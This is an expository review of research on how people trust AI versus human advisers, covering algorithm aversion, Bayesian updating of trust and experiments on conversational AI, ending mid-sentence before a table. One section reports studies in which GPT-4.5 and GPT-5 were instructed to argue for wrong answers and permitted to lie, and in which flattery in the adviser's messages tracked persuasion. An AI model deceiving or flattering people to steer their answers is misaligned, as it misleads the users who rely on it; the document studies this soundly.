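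Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an average of −0.15 across 287 effect sizes, where negative values mean a preference for humans. After accounting for differences between the studies, they also found a shift towards AI of about 0.02 a year. If that trend continued, the average preference for humans would disappear in seven or eight years. But individual effects ran from −2.04 to 1.53, and the middle half lay between about −0.43 and 0.26, so the average would hardly help predict how people would react to one particular system.

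*A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) also finds a preference for humans. It reports that customers respond less favourably on average when firms bring in AI agents, and attributes this to prejudice against AI. But prejudice alone cannot explain why people sometimes prefer the algorithm. These meta-analyses draw on much of the same literature, so their agreement about the average is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sets of experiments.

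Zehnle and colleagues found that consumers reacted worst to AI with a physical body, such as robots, whereas Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI, where it occurred, was stronger for robots than for software. Both findings could be true if people welcome robots for jobs that robots seem to do well and dislike them for other jobs, but neither study establishes this explanation.

### Rating advice and acting on it

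People may rate AI advice as highly as human advice and still decline to follow it. In *The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, Jin, Yang and colleagues separated studies where people evaluated advice as bystanders from those where they had to decide whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference for human or AI content. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but less so when the decision felt distant or had little to do with them. In an example from the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people were more likely to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, but rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to act.

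Other evidence also suggests, though less clearly, that people are more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation of AI in attitudes than in behaviour. In Li and colleagues' simple comparison, average attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17) did not differ significantly, but once they accounted for other differences between the studies, behaviour was less favourable to AI than attitudes by 0.27.

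One likely reason is that someone who acts on advice risks losing something if it is bad, while a bystander does not. Acting on advice can also mean giving up one's own judgement. Logg and colleagues had participants choose whether to stake a bonus on their own estimate or the algorithm's. On average, participants were more confident in the algorithm's estimate, but 34% still chose their own. Some of them may have trusted themselves more, but Logg and colleagues also cite research showing that people sometimes follow their intuition while admitting that another answer is more likely to be correct.

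People can also behave more favourably towards AI than their attitudes suggest. Li and colleagues found greater acceptance in studies that offered participants extra rewards. The graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed used AI heavily while describing it as error-prone. So a survey of attitudes to AI cannot show how much people will rely on it, or even whether they will rely on it more or less than their answers imply.

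For delegation, it matters even more whether the AI advises or acts. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.34 lower when an AI carried out a task with little human involvement than when it gave advice that people could ignore. Experiments that measure the weight of advice leave the final answer to the participant, so they may overstate how willing people are to hand work over to a machine.

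### General readiness to trust machines

Some people may be more willing than others to trust any machine, whatever the task, but these studies mostly measured stand-ins for that attitude, such as age or familiarity with algorithms. Age is a poor stand-in, as older participants in Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did. Li and colleagues found no effect of age or gender on acceptance of AI, and Bailey and colleagues found no effect of either on advice-taking in general.

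Participants who scored higher on a numeracy test tended to give the algorithm more weight, but the correlation was only 0.21, so numeracy accounted for about 4% of the variation. In a later experiment, people who claimed to know more about algorithms took less advice from both algorithms and humans.

Professional expertise had a larger effect. Logg and colleagues gave the same estimation and forecasting tasks to 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 members of the public. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. After receiving the algorithm's advice, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public. The comparison rests on three forecasts, and the two groups differed in other ways, but it suggests that experts can lose accuracy by discounting all advice, even if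 they have no particular distrust of algorithms.

Country-level differences are harder to interpret because countries differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate a general readiness to trust machines. Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use, and stronger appreciation where unemployment was low. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the paper, suggests in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. Li and colleagues found slightly higher acceptance in English-speaking countries.

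### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (2024, revised February 2026), Fu and Hanaki tested people's first expectations about a language model. They gave 87 students in Osaka 30 news articles. Ten were written by people, ten by GPT-2 (an early language model), and ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or another student, and gave a final answer. They did not see their results until the end. In 2025, the researchers repeated the ChatGPT condition with new students and added two conditions, one with advice from linguists and one with advice from students in the earlier sessions.

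| Adviser | Sessions | Weight of advice | Accuracy of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2023–24 | 59% | 72.1% |
| Fellow students | 2023–24 | 33% | 71.9% |
| Linguists | 2025 | 55% | 69.2% |
| ChatGPT | 2025 | 51% | 72.2% |
| Earlier students | 2025 | 32% | 71.6% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average miss in percentage points. Someone who answered "50" for every article would have scored 60.3%.

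ChatGPT's advice was barely more accurate than other students' advice, but participants gave it nearly twice the weight. Participants' own first estimates were about 71% accurate, so giving either source a weight near 50% would have been roughly right if the errors were independent. By that standard, participants underweighted other students' advice much more than they overweighted ChatGPT's.

In 2025, participants gave more weight to the linguists' advice than to ChatGPT's, although the linguists' advice was the least accurate in the table. Unlike the students, the linguists were not paid for accuracy, so the figure may understate how accurate they could be. Participants knew none of this and had only the description "linguistic expert" to go by, which led them to give the advice more weight than it deserved.

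The advisers in this experiment gave their own estimates, whereas participants in Logg and colleagues' experiment saw identical numbers under different labels. Part of the gap in reliance could therefore come from the advice itself. GPT-4 had also answered a vaguer question than the students, because the researchers' prompt asked how "real" each article was without explaining that this meant the percentage written by a human.

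Fu and Hanaki also asked participants whether AI or humans would judge the articles more accurately, and people relied more on advice from the source they chose. In the first sessions, they asked this after the task, when the advice could already have influenced the answer, but in 2025 they asked beforehand.

The preference for ChatGPT over peers may not hold for every task. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that people did not generally rely more on AI than on peers for numerical estimates. People might expect a language model to have a special advantage in spotting machine-written text.

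Expectations may also be changing, and not only in AI's favour. The weight students gave ChatGPT's advice fell from 59% in the first sessions to 51% in 2025, even though the 2025 students used ChatGPT more often in daily life and its advice was just as accurate. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed. The drop could have other causes, since each group had about 45 students and the questionnaire had moved to earlier in the session, but it is a reason not to assume that familiarity with a language model increases trust in it.

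## How people update on successes and failures

Once people have seen some results, they can weigh their first expectation against a track record. The standard rule for combining the two, from Bayesian statistics, treats the expectation as if it were an earlier record of *a* successes and *b* failures and adds the real results to it:

expected reliability = (a + successes) / (a + b + trials)

Suppose the manager starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 for the assistant's legal memos. The manager then expects 80% of them to be right, and holds that belief as firmly as someone who has seen eight of ten memos turn out right. If the next four memos are all wrong, the expected reliability falls to 8/14, or about 57%. A manager who updates only half as much ends at about 69%.

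The firmer the starting belief, the less each result should change it. Here are three managers who all start at 80%:

| Starting belief | After one failure | After four failures |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | 40% | 16% |
| a = 8, b = 2 | 73% | 57% |
| a = 80, b = 20 | 79% | 77% |

All three follow the rule correctly, so it is hard to tell whether someone has reacted too little or too much to a failure. Someone who lowers their estimate to 69% after four failures has made half the correct adjustment if their starting belief carried as much weight as ten memos, but exactly the correct adjustment if it carried as much weight as 24.

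The rule also makes a good reputation easier to damage than to improve. If the estimate starts at 80%, with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, one more success raises it by about 2 points, while one failure lowers it by about 7. The failure has a larger effect because the manager expected it less. For an adviser who starts at 20%, a success moves the estimate further than a failure does.

### Advisers and subordinates

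In three studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice, and in a fourth, how much they would pay for it. People formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, so an adviser could probably lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. According to a summary of this work by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, people soon gave more weight to good advisers than to the rest, but treated average and poor advisers much alike.

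The rule predicts some of this unevenness for advisers with good reputations, so it is not necessarily a bias. It would be a bias if failures reduced trust in an adviser more than the rule predicts, or if trust rose too little when poor advisers improved.

Studies of managers have looked at whom they delegate to rather than how they react to each result. *Predictors and Consequences of Delegation* (Leana, 1986) found that supervisors at an insurance company delegated more to claims adjusters they saw as capable and trustworthy. *Determinants of Delegation and Consultation by Managers* (Yukl and Fu, 1999) found that managers delegated more to subordinates who were competent, shared their objectives, had worked for them longer and got on well with them.

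Managers may behave this way because they learn from track records, but there are other possible explanations. Subordinates who get more responsibility also get more chances to look competent, and those who stay for years may be the ones their manager trusted from the start. Neither study shows how far a manager's trust falls after one bad piece of work.

### Betting on people and algorithms

To compare how people learn about other people and about machines, researchers need both to perform equally well. Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) matched the two in *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*. Their 25 participants lay in a brain scanner and followed an invented financial asset that rose or fell each round. In most rounds, they saw either a face, representing a person who had made predictions in an earlier session, or an abstract pattern, representing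 an algorithm. They bet on whether that forecaster would be right, then saw the prediction, followed by what the asset did. They won a dollar if their bet was correct and lost a dollar if it was wrong.

Each participant had 88 rounds with human forecasters and 88 with algorithms. Every forecaster had a fixed accuracy rate between 30% and 70%, which participants had to work out from the results.

The researchers compared several explanations of how participants learned. Three of them used the formula above with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, a weak initial belief of 50%, but differed in what they counted as a success. One counted correct predictions. Another counted predictions that matched what the participant would have guessed. The third, which fitted the bets best, counted both, so participants updated once when they saw whether the forecaster agreed with them and again when they saw the outcome.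 After a single round, the estimates would be:

| Forecaster's prediction | Counting outcomes only | Counting agreement and outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Right, participant agreed | 67% | 75% |
| Right, participant disagreed | 67% | 50% |
| Wrong, participant agreed | 33% | 50% |
| Wrong, participant disagreed | 33% | 25% |

Participants in this experiment were wrong to count a forecaster's agreement with their own view as a sign of accuracy, because each forecaster's accuracy was fixed and unrelated to how the asset behaved. But the researchers had told them that the forecasters were tracking the asset, which made agreement a sensible clue, since a forecaster who predicts a likely rise and turns out wrong may just be unlucky. Agreement would be a worse clue for the manager, who knows little law. The manager would give credit for a memo that matched their hunch before the regulator had decided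 anything, even if the hunch was no better than chance.

Overall, participants learned about people and algorithms in the same way. A difference appeared only when the researchers separated the predictions that participants probably agreed with from the rest. Participants gave human forecasters more credit for a correct prediction if they had agreed with it, but agreement made little difference to how much credit they gave algorithms.

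Participants also penalised algorithms more than people for some wrong predictions, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. The abstract and discussion describe them as predictions that participants had agreed with, while two sentences in the results describe them as predictions that participants had disagreed with. The fitted learning rates, which measure how far each kind of result moved people's estimates, support the abstract. The rate for wrong predictions was higher for algorithms than for people when participants had agreed with the prediction, and the gap was notably smaller when they had disagreed. Some doubt remains because the researchers could fit these rates only to the group as a whole.

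If the abstract is right, people partly excuse a human for a mistake they would have made themselves, but are less willing to excuse an algorithm. Boorman and colleagues speculate that participants saw the human forecasters as more like themselves. The effect appeared in both halves of the experiment, but it needs a larger replication because there were only 25 participants and several results were only just significant at the usual 5% level.

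### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people learn differently about machines than about people. In the first of its five studies, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores and work experience to predict how real students had ranked in success among their classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the correct answers, a third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's and the correct answers, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast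 within five percentiles of the truth.

In Study 2, every participant saw both sets of results, and the bonus rule varied. The later studies changed the task or the human alternative. The average misses in the table below come from the practice rounds and are measured in percentiles for students and ranks for states.

| Study | Task | Human alternative | People | Model's average miss | Human's average miss |
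|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Business students | Oneself | 361 | 23.1 | 26.7 |
| 2 | Business students | Oneself | 206 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| 3a | Ranking US states by air passengers | Oneself | 410 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 3b | Ranking US states by air passengers | Oneself | 1,036 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| 4 | Business students | Another participant | 354 | 23.1 | 26.7 |

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing both the model's and the human's results lowered the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in Study 1, 23 in Study 4, and 13 to 16 in the two airline studies, compared with people who had not seen the model perform. These figures are estimated from the published test statistics. Of those who saw both sets of results, 83% had watched the model beat the human, and even they chose it less often than people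 who had not seen it perform, although in Study 3a the difference could have been chance. Seeing the human's errors did not significantly reduce the share choosing the human.

In Study 1, people who had seen no results expected 47% of the model's forecasts and 37% of their own to fall within five percentiles of the truth, but the average bonuses imply that the real figures were about 18% and 14%. People who had seen 15 of the model's forecasts expected 28% of its forecasts to be that accurate, and people who had seen 15 of their own expected 27% of theirs to be.

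These averages fit the updating formula if people gave their starting belief about the model as much weight as about 9 forecasts, and their starting belief about themselves as much as about 20. The same calculation for Study 4 gives about 19 for the model and 41 for the human, who was a stranger. These estimates are rough because they compare different groups of people and assume that forecasts were as accurate in the practice rounds as in the paid ones. But in both studies, people seem to have held their beliefs about the model about half as firmly as their beliefs about the human.

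People started out far too optimistic about both the model and the human, so learning faster about the model brought them closer to the truth. Their mistake was in how they then chose between the two. In Study 1, people who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to be within five percentiles more often than they would be (37% against 32%). Across the studies, though, most people chose the model only when they were more confident in it than in the human, and most chose the human when they were equally confident in both.

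In Study 1, relying on their own forecasts instead of the model's would have cost people only $0.40 on average, since the model would have earned them $1.78 and their own forecasts $1.38, out of a possible $10. The model was barely better than guessing the 50th percentile for every student, which would have been off by about 25 points on average if the students were spread evenly. In the airline studies, the model made about half as much error as people did, and seeing its results put fewer people off using it. Participants may have noticed how accurate it was, but the task and the bonus rule also differed.

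### Replications and mixed results

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested the effect with 452 people who estimated how many calls a call centre would receive. Participants practised eight times, some with an adviser and some without, and then made a ninth estimate for a bonus. The researchers described the adviser as either an industry expert or prediction software. The advice and its errors were identical under both labels, but in some groups the adviser improved during practice. The table shows the weight that participants gave the advice in the final round:

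| Experience with the adviser | Human expert | Software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 75% |
| Errors stayed about the same | 64% | 40% |
| Errors shrank over time | 55% | 64% |

After people had experience with software that did not improve, its influence fell from 75% to 40%, while the human's influence did not fall. This supports Dietvorst and colleagues, though the direct comparison between human and software in the middle row (64% against 40%) was only marginally significant.

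People who saw the software err may still have used it reasonably well. The adviser that did not improve was off by 5.5% on average, as were participants in a pretest. If the adviser's errors were independent of the participants' errors, the best weight to give its advice would be 50%. By that standard, people with no experience of the software relied on it about 25 points too much, and those who had seen its errors about 10 points too little.

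Leffrang and colleagues found no extra penalty for an algorithm's mistake compared with an expert's. Their 87 participants decided how high to stack sandbags against a flood in each of ten rounds, with advice labeled as coming from either an "algorithm" or an "expert". The first round's advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens. The advice in the other nine rounds was good. After the bad advice, the weight people gave the advice changed by almost the same amount for the algorithm and the expert (a difference of 0.7 percentage points). By the last round, it had risen about 28 points more for the algorithm, although this result was significant only at the 10% level until the researchers accounted for people's initial expectations.

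The study was too small to rule out aversion. The standard error was nearly 14 points, so the true difference just after the bad advice could have been 25 points in either direction. Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast. A record that long should have made them less sensitive to a single error, whoever made it.

Longer experience can also increase reliance on an imperfect AI. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, summarises six studies by Kyootai Lee and colleagues in which people rated companies' credit with AI advice across three sessions. As participants saw how accurate they and the AI had been, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, they relied on it more, and their ratings became more accurate. They still tended to stay too close to their first estimates, slightly more so when the adviser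 was human.

The findings may conflict partly because the studies differed in whether people could rely on advice partially. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose either the model or the human, so a small loss of confidence could change the decision. Participants in the credit and flood studies could take part of the advice and adjust as they went. However, Berger and colleagues also allowed partial reliance and still found a large drop.

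How harshly people judge a mistake also depends on who they think normally makes the decision. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 1,199 people descriptions of identical errors by humans and algorithms. People judged the algorithm more harshly when they read that humans conventionally made such decisions. When they read that algorithms conventionally made them, this bias shrank or disappeared, and some recommendations for the future even disfavored the human who had erred. If this applies outside written scenarios, people may become more forgiving of AI errors in jobs that AI routinely does.

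### Signs of learning and a little control

People may give up on algorithms partly because they don't expect them to improve. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies thought the model weighed information more consistently than people did, but that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed algorithms could not learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm could learn reduced this aversion.

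In Berger and colleagues' experiment, seeing the software improve raised the weight people gave its advice from 40% to 64%. The improving software was less accurate on average during practice (6.3% error against 5.5%) because its first estimate was off by 12%, but by the eighth round both versions were off by about 4.5%. Giving the improving software more weight was reasonable because its improvement suggested it would do better next time. The simple updating formula doesn't account for this trend because it counts every result equally, regardless of age.

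A human assistant whose manager corrects a legal memo may remember the correction for years. A language model can use the correction in the same conversation, but the underlying model normally stays the same until the developer releases a new version. So a manager can reasonably forgive the person sooner than the model.

Giving people some control over an algorithm's output also makes them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did. Those given the 10-percentile limit changed the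 predictions by less than 5 percentiles on average.

These participants knew the model was imperfect but had not watched it fail. In a later study in the same manuscript, being able to adjust the forecasts also kept people from losing confidence in the model after it made mistakes. The published version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* concludes that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much.

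Other researchers have replicated the finding about control, with some difficulty. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* confirmed that people used an algorithm more when they could change its output slightly, but found that letting them influence its design had only a limited effect. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, partly confirmed the benefit of controlling the output and reported problems reproducing earlier results.

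Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can improve their decisions even if the adjustments make the forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which adjustments reduced accuracy, but their own participants did better when they could make limited changes, because more of them used the model. A manager who edits a language model's memo is in a similar position, except that nothing limits the changes.

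### When one error should change a lot

A sharp loss of trust after one error is rational when the starting belief is weak. In the first table, the manager whose starting belief carried only as much weight as one memo was right to go from 80% to 40% after one failure. Someone trying a new AI tool for the first time may have a starting belief that is not much stronger.

One error can also reveal a fault that will cause many more. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 90% chance that a language model reads the company's accounts correctly, in which case 97% of its spreadsheets will be right. There is a 10% chance that it misreads the currency column, in which case only 20% will be right. The manager should expect 89% of the spreadsheets to be right. If the first one is wrong, the chance of the currency fault becomes

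(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 75%

and the expected reliability falls to 39%. The counting formula would give a much smaller drop for anyone with a reasonably firm belief, because it treats each result as a separate draw at a fixed rate and leaves no room for a fault that affects most of the work. The manager should also find out why the spreadsheet was wrong. If the cause was a typing error in the request, trust in the model should hardly change.

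Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had no such reason to abandon the model. They usually saw 10 or 15 forecasts, not one, and the model missed because the outcomes were hard to predict, not because it had a fault that someone could find. The misses were a good reason to lower their estimate of the model's accuracy, but not to choose a less accurate human over it.

A small, correct change in belief can also cause a sharp drop in use. If the manager rates the model at 82% and the assistant at 80%, a single failure by the model may lower its rating below the assistant's, and the manager may then give the assistant all the memos. An observer who saw only that switch might conclude that the manager had lost faith in the model, even though the manager's estimate had fallen by only a few points.

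The switch may then last longer than it should. The manager no longer sees the model's results, so has no way to correct an estimate of its reliability that is too low. By contrast, an estimate that is too high leads to more use and more chances to discover errors. The researcher de Véricourt similarly says in a press release from the German science news service idw that people may override machines because they have too few opportunities to learn how to use them well, and not only because they distrust them. A human assistant who loses a task after an unlucky start can also be underrated for too long. The manager could check for this by occasionally giving the rejected agent a memo and comparing its answer with the regulator's decision.

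## Trust in conversational AI with and without feedback

A manager who compares a model's memo with the regulator's decision gets feedback, as did participants in most of the learning experiments described so far. People who use a language model at work often get none, or get it too late to learn much from it. If the model says the company needs a licence, and the regulator grants one six months later without comment, the manager may never find out whether the company needed it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects that calibrating trust requires someone who can tell which outputs were correct, and that nobody can do this for many real decisions.

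*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an adviser's record affects people's reliance on it, with and without feedback. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plans before analysing the results.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many were counterintuitive. One asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls). Students in the first two experiments got 49% right, no better than guessing.

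Each participant then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, in a text chat with "an advisor", and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. The instructions warned participants that the advisor might be wrong but did not say it was an AI.

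In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants who got feedback learned the right answer after each of these conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
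|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The percentages from Experiments 1 and 2 are not comparable with those from Experiment 3, because the last question differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, it was a question the participant felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In Experiment 3, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance.

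### With feedback

The 123 students in Experiment 1 clearly relied more on an adviser that had always been right than on one that had always been wrong. There was weaker evidence that they relied on an adviser that had been right half the time any differently from either of the other two.

The students had some reason to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four, as 61% of them did. They knew little about the last question, and their confidence ratings imply that they gave their own answer only about a 60% chance of being right. The feedback had also shown them that their own judgement was unreliable, because the researchers had deliberately picked two questions that each student had answered confidently and wrongly.

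By the updating rule in the previous section, someone who begins by expecting 80% accuracy, as firmly as if they had seen ten results, should still expect 57% after four failures. If they are 60% confident in their own answer, the adviser's answer then has a 47% chance of being right, which is close to even. Someone with a weaker starting belief should have kept their own answer. The students did learn something, since they gave in to the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

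A good record also made people easier to mislead. The adviser argued for the wrong answer on half of the last questions, and students whose adviser had always been right accepted it 96% of the time. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but the researchers had changed the adviser's behavior. A manager could face a similar problem if an update makes a previously reliable model worse at some task.

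### Without feedback

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students, but nobody told them the right answers. The adviser's record made no difference (90%, 88% and 89%). Jones and colleagues had predicted that students would still come to trust the bad adviser less, because its answers might contradict each other or include something they knew was false.

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 therefore randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. In conversations with feedback, 67% switched to the adviser's answer when the adviser had always been right, and 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

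Yet the students often resisted false claims. In the first conversation of Experiments 1 and 2, before the adviser had any record, students who disagreed with it accepted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. True answers had a larger advantage over false ones among people who were more confident in their own view. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a true answer was about 1 percentage point more persuasive than a false one to someone with 50% confidence, but 17 points more to someone with 90% confidence.

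So students without feedback turned down many of the bad adviser's early answers, then relied on it just as much as other students relied on a good one. They had some suspicions, since students in Experiment 2 who rated how often the adviser was wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, gave the always-right adviser 3.0 on average and the always-wrong one 4.0. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

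That caution was sensible, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An adviser that contradicted one of those answers was therefore almost as likely to be right as wrong. The manager would be better able to spot an error when a model misstates something the manager actually knows, such as how many people the company employs.

These conversations were also very short, averaging 1.2 minutes in Experiment 1, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Someone who works with a model for months has more chances to notice contradictions and more reason to look for them. The experiments show that people can fail to learn from five short chats, but they don't show that people would never learn without feedback.

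### What conversation adds

In Experiment 3, half of the students saw a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer, with no reasons, instead of having a conversation. On the last question, 17% of them switched to the adviser's answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

A source's record also affected whether people followed its hints. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The researchers' main measure showed no reliable sign that the record mattered more in conversation than in hints, although a secondary measure, the change in people's confidence, suggested that it might. Conversation seems mainly to have made the adviser more persuasive, whatever its record.

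The hints came from "The LLM Assistant" while the chat partner was called "an advisor", so the different labels could explain some of the gap. They probably don't explain much of it, since 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 in Experiment 4 could tell it was an AI.

Conversation helped people tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the adviser accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones. With bare hints, they accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. Reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing, but a knowledgeable reader can also check them.

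Jones and colleagues also found that flattery in the adviser's opening message was correlated with successful persuasion, even after they accounted for several features of the participant's first message, such as whether it expressed disagreement. This correlation doesn't show that flattery caused the persuasion. GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 8%.

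People who enjoyed effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

### GPT-5 and human advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and both had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The advice went to 263 US adults, all of whom got feedback. Their last question was one they felt about 90% confident about, and the adviser was right about it half the time.

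Over all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. This gap existed before any adviser had a track record. In first conversations where the person and the adviser disagreed, people adopted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human's answer 50% of the time.

By the last question, a perfect record had helped GPT-5 much more than it had helped human advisers. GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. The two human groups had only 70 and 53 people, so the true benefit of a perfect record for human advisers could be anywhere from about −12 to +24 points. The difference between GPT-5 and the humans was still too large to attribute to chance.

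Jones and colleagues offer two possible explanations. People may see machines as more consistent than humans, and so treat a machine's past success as better evidence of how it will perform next. Or the human advisers may have explained their answers so badly that being right did little to improve their reputation.

The second explanation has better support. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for a true answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", and another that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. People who saw an adviser make such claims and still keep turning out to be right might reasonably have attributed its success to luck.

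People's later ratings also suggest this. They thought the always-right humans and the always-right GPT-5 had been wrong about equally rarely (2.8 and 2.4 on the seven-point scale), but said they would be less likely to follow the humans' advice in a real situation (4.3 against 5.4). So they had noticed the humans' successes but not fully credited them. However, a belief that machines are more consistent could also explain these ratings.

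Other evidence also counts against the idea that people simply learn more from a machine's record. In Boorman and colleagues' betting experiment, where forecasters gave predictions without reasons, people learned about humans and algorithms in much the same way overall. In Experiment 4, 53% of people with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and what they believed made no clear difference to how often they switched. This is only a rough test, because the published comparison does not separate advisers with good records from the rest. A better test would give people identical messages and vary only whether the adviser was described as human.

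The humans were more likely held back by knowing too little about the questions than by having their answers assigned. They were about as persuasive when arguing for the answer they had originally chosen (50%) as when arguing against it (48%). A human assistant who has spent two days on a legal memo should explain it much better, so the small benefit in this experiment doesn't mean that managers ignore a good assistant's record.

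Experiment 4 also bears on whether people gain trust in a model as it proves itself. In their planned test, Jones and colleagues found no significant rise between the first conversation and the last for advisers that had always been right. But the adviser argued for the truth more often in the first conversations, which made those conversations an unfair baseline. In a fairer comparison, GPT-5's success rate rose from 74% before it had a record to 90% after a perfect one, and fell to 55% after a half-right one. The rise was only just statistically significant, and was not significant in another version of the analysis. Trust in the model started high, so it had more room to fall than to rise.

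### Mistaken or misleading

Feedback helped people see that an adviser was often wrong, but not why. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong adviser was a model following instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Students with this adviser rated that explanation about as likely (5.9 out of 7) as the adviser having made errors (5.7).

The two questions were separate, so someone could sensibly give both a high rating. But the students seem to have missed a clue in the record. An adviser guessing at random would get all four two-choice questions wrong only once in 16 tries, so four errors in a row suggest that the adviser was misleading them or shared a common misconception. A misconception was a real possibility, since the students had got two of the four questions wrong themselves.

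Without feedback, students in Experiment 2 thought the always-wrong adviser was less likely to have made errors than the half-right one (4.1 against 4.9).

The cause of an error affects what the person should do next. If a model writes an incorrect memo because it lacks the latest version of the statute, the manager can supply that version. If a company has set up an assistant to steer customers towards its own products, giving the assistant more information won't stop the steering. Jones and colleagues worry that people who mistake such steering for a lack of information will not be cautious enough.

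### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Earlier research found that people can sometimes learn about advisers without feedback, as Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants did while guessing the dates of historical events. Jones and colleagues point out that an adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 shows their ignorance. A choice between two answers reveals much less about the adviser.

People can also use their own opinions, by trusting advisers who agree with them. For two-choice questions, if the person's and the adviser's errors are independent,

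agreement rate = (own accuracy × adviser's accuracy) + (own error rate × adviser's error rate)

The first part covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions that both get wrong. The table shows how often a person would agree with a mediocre adviser and a better one:

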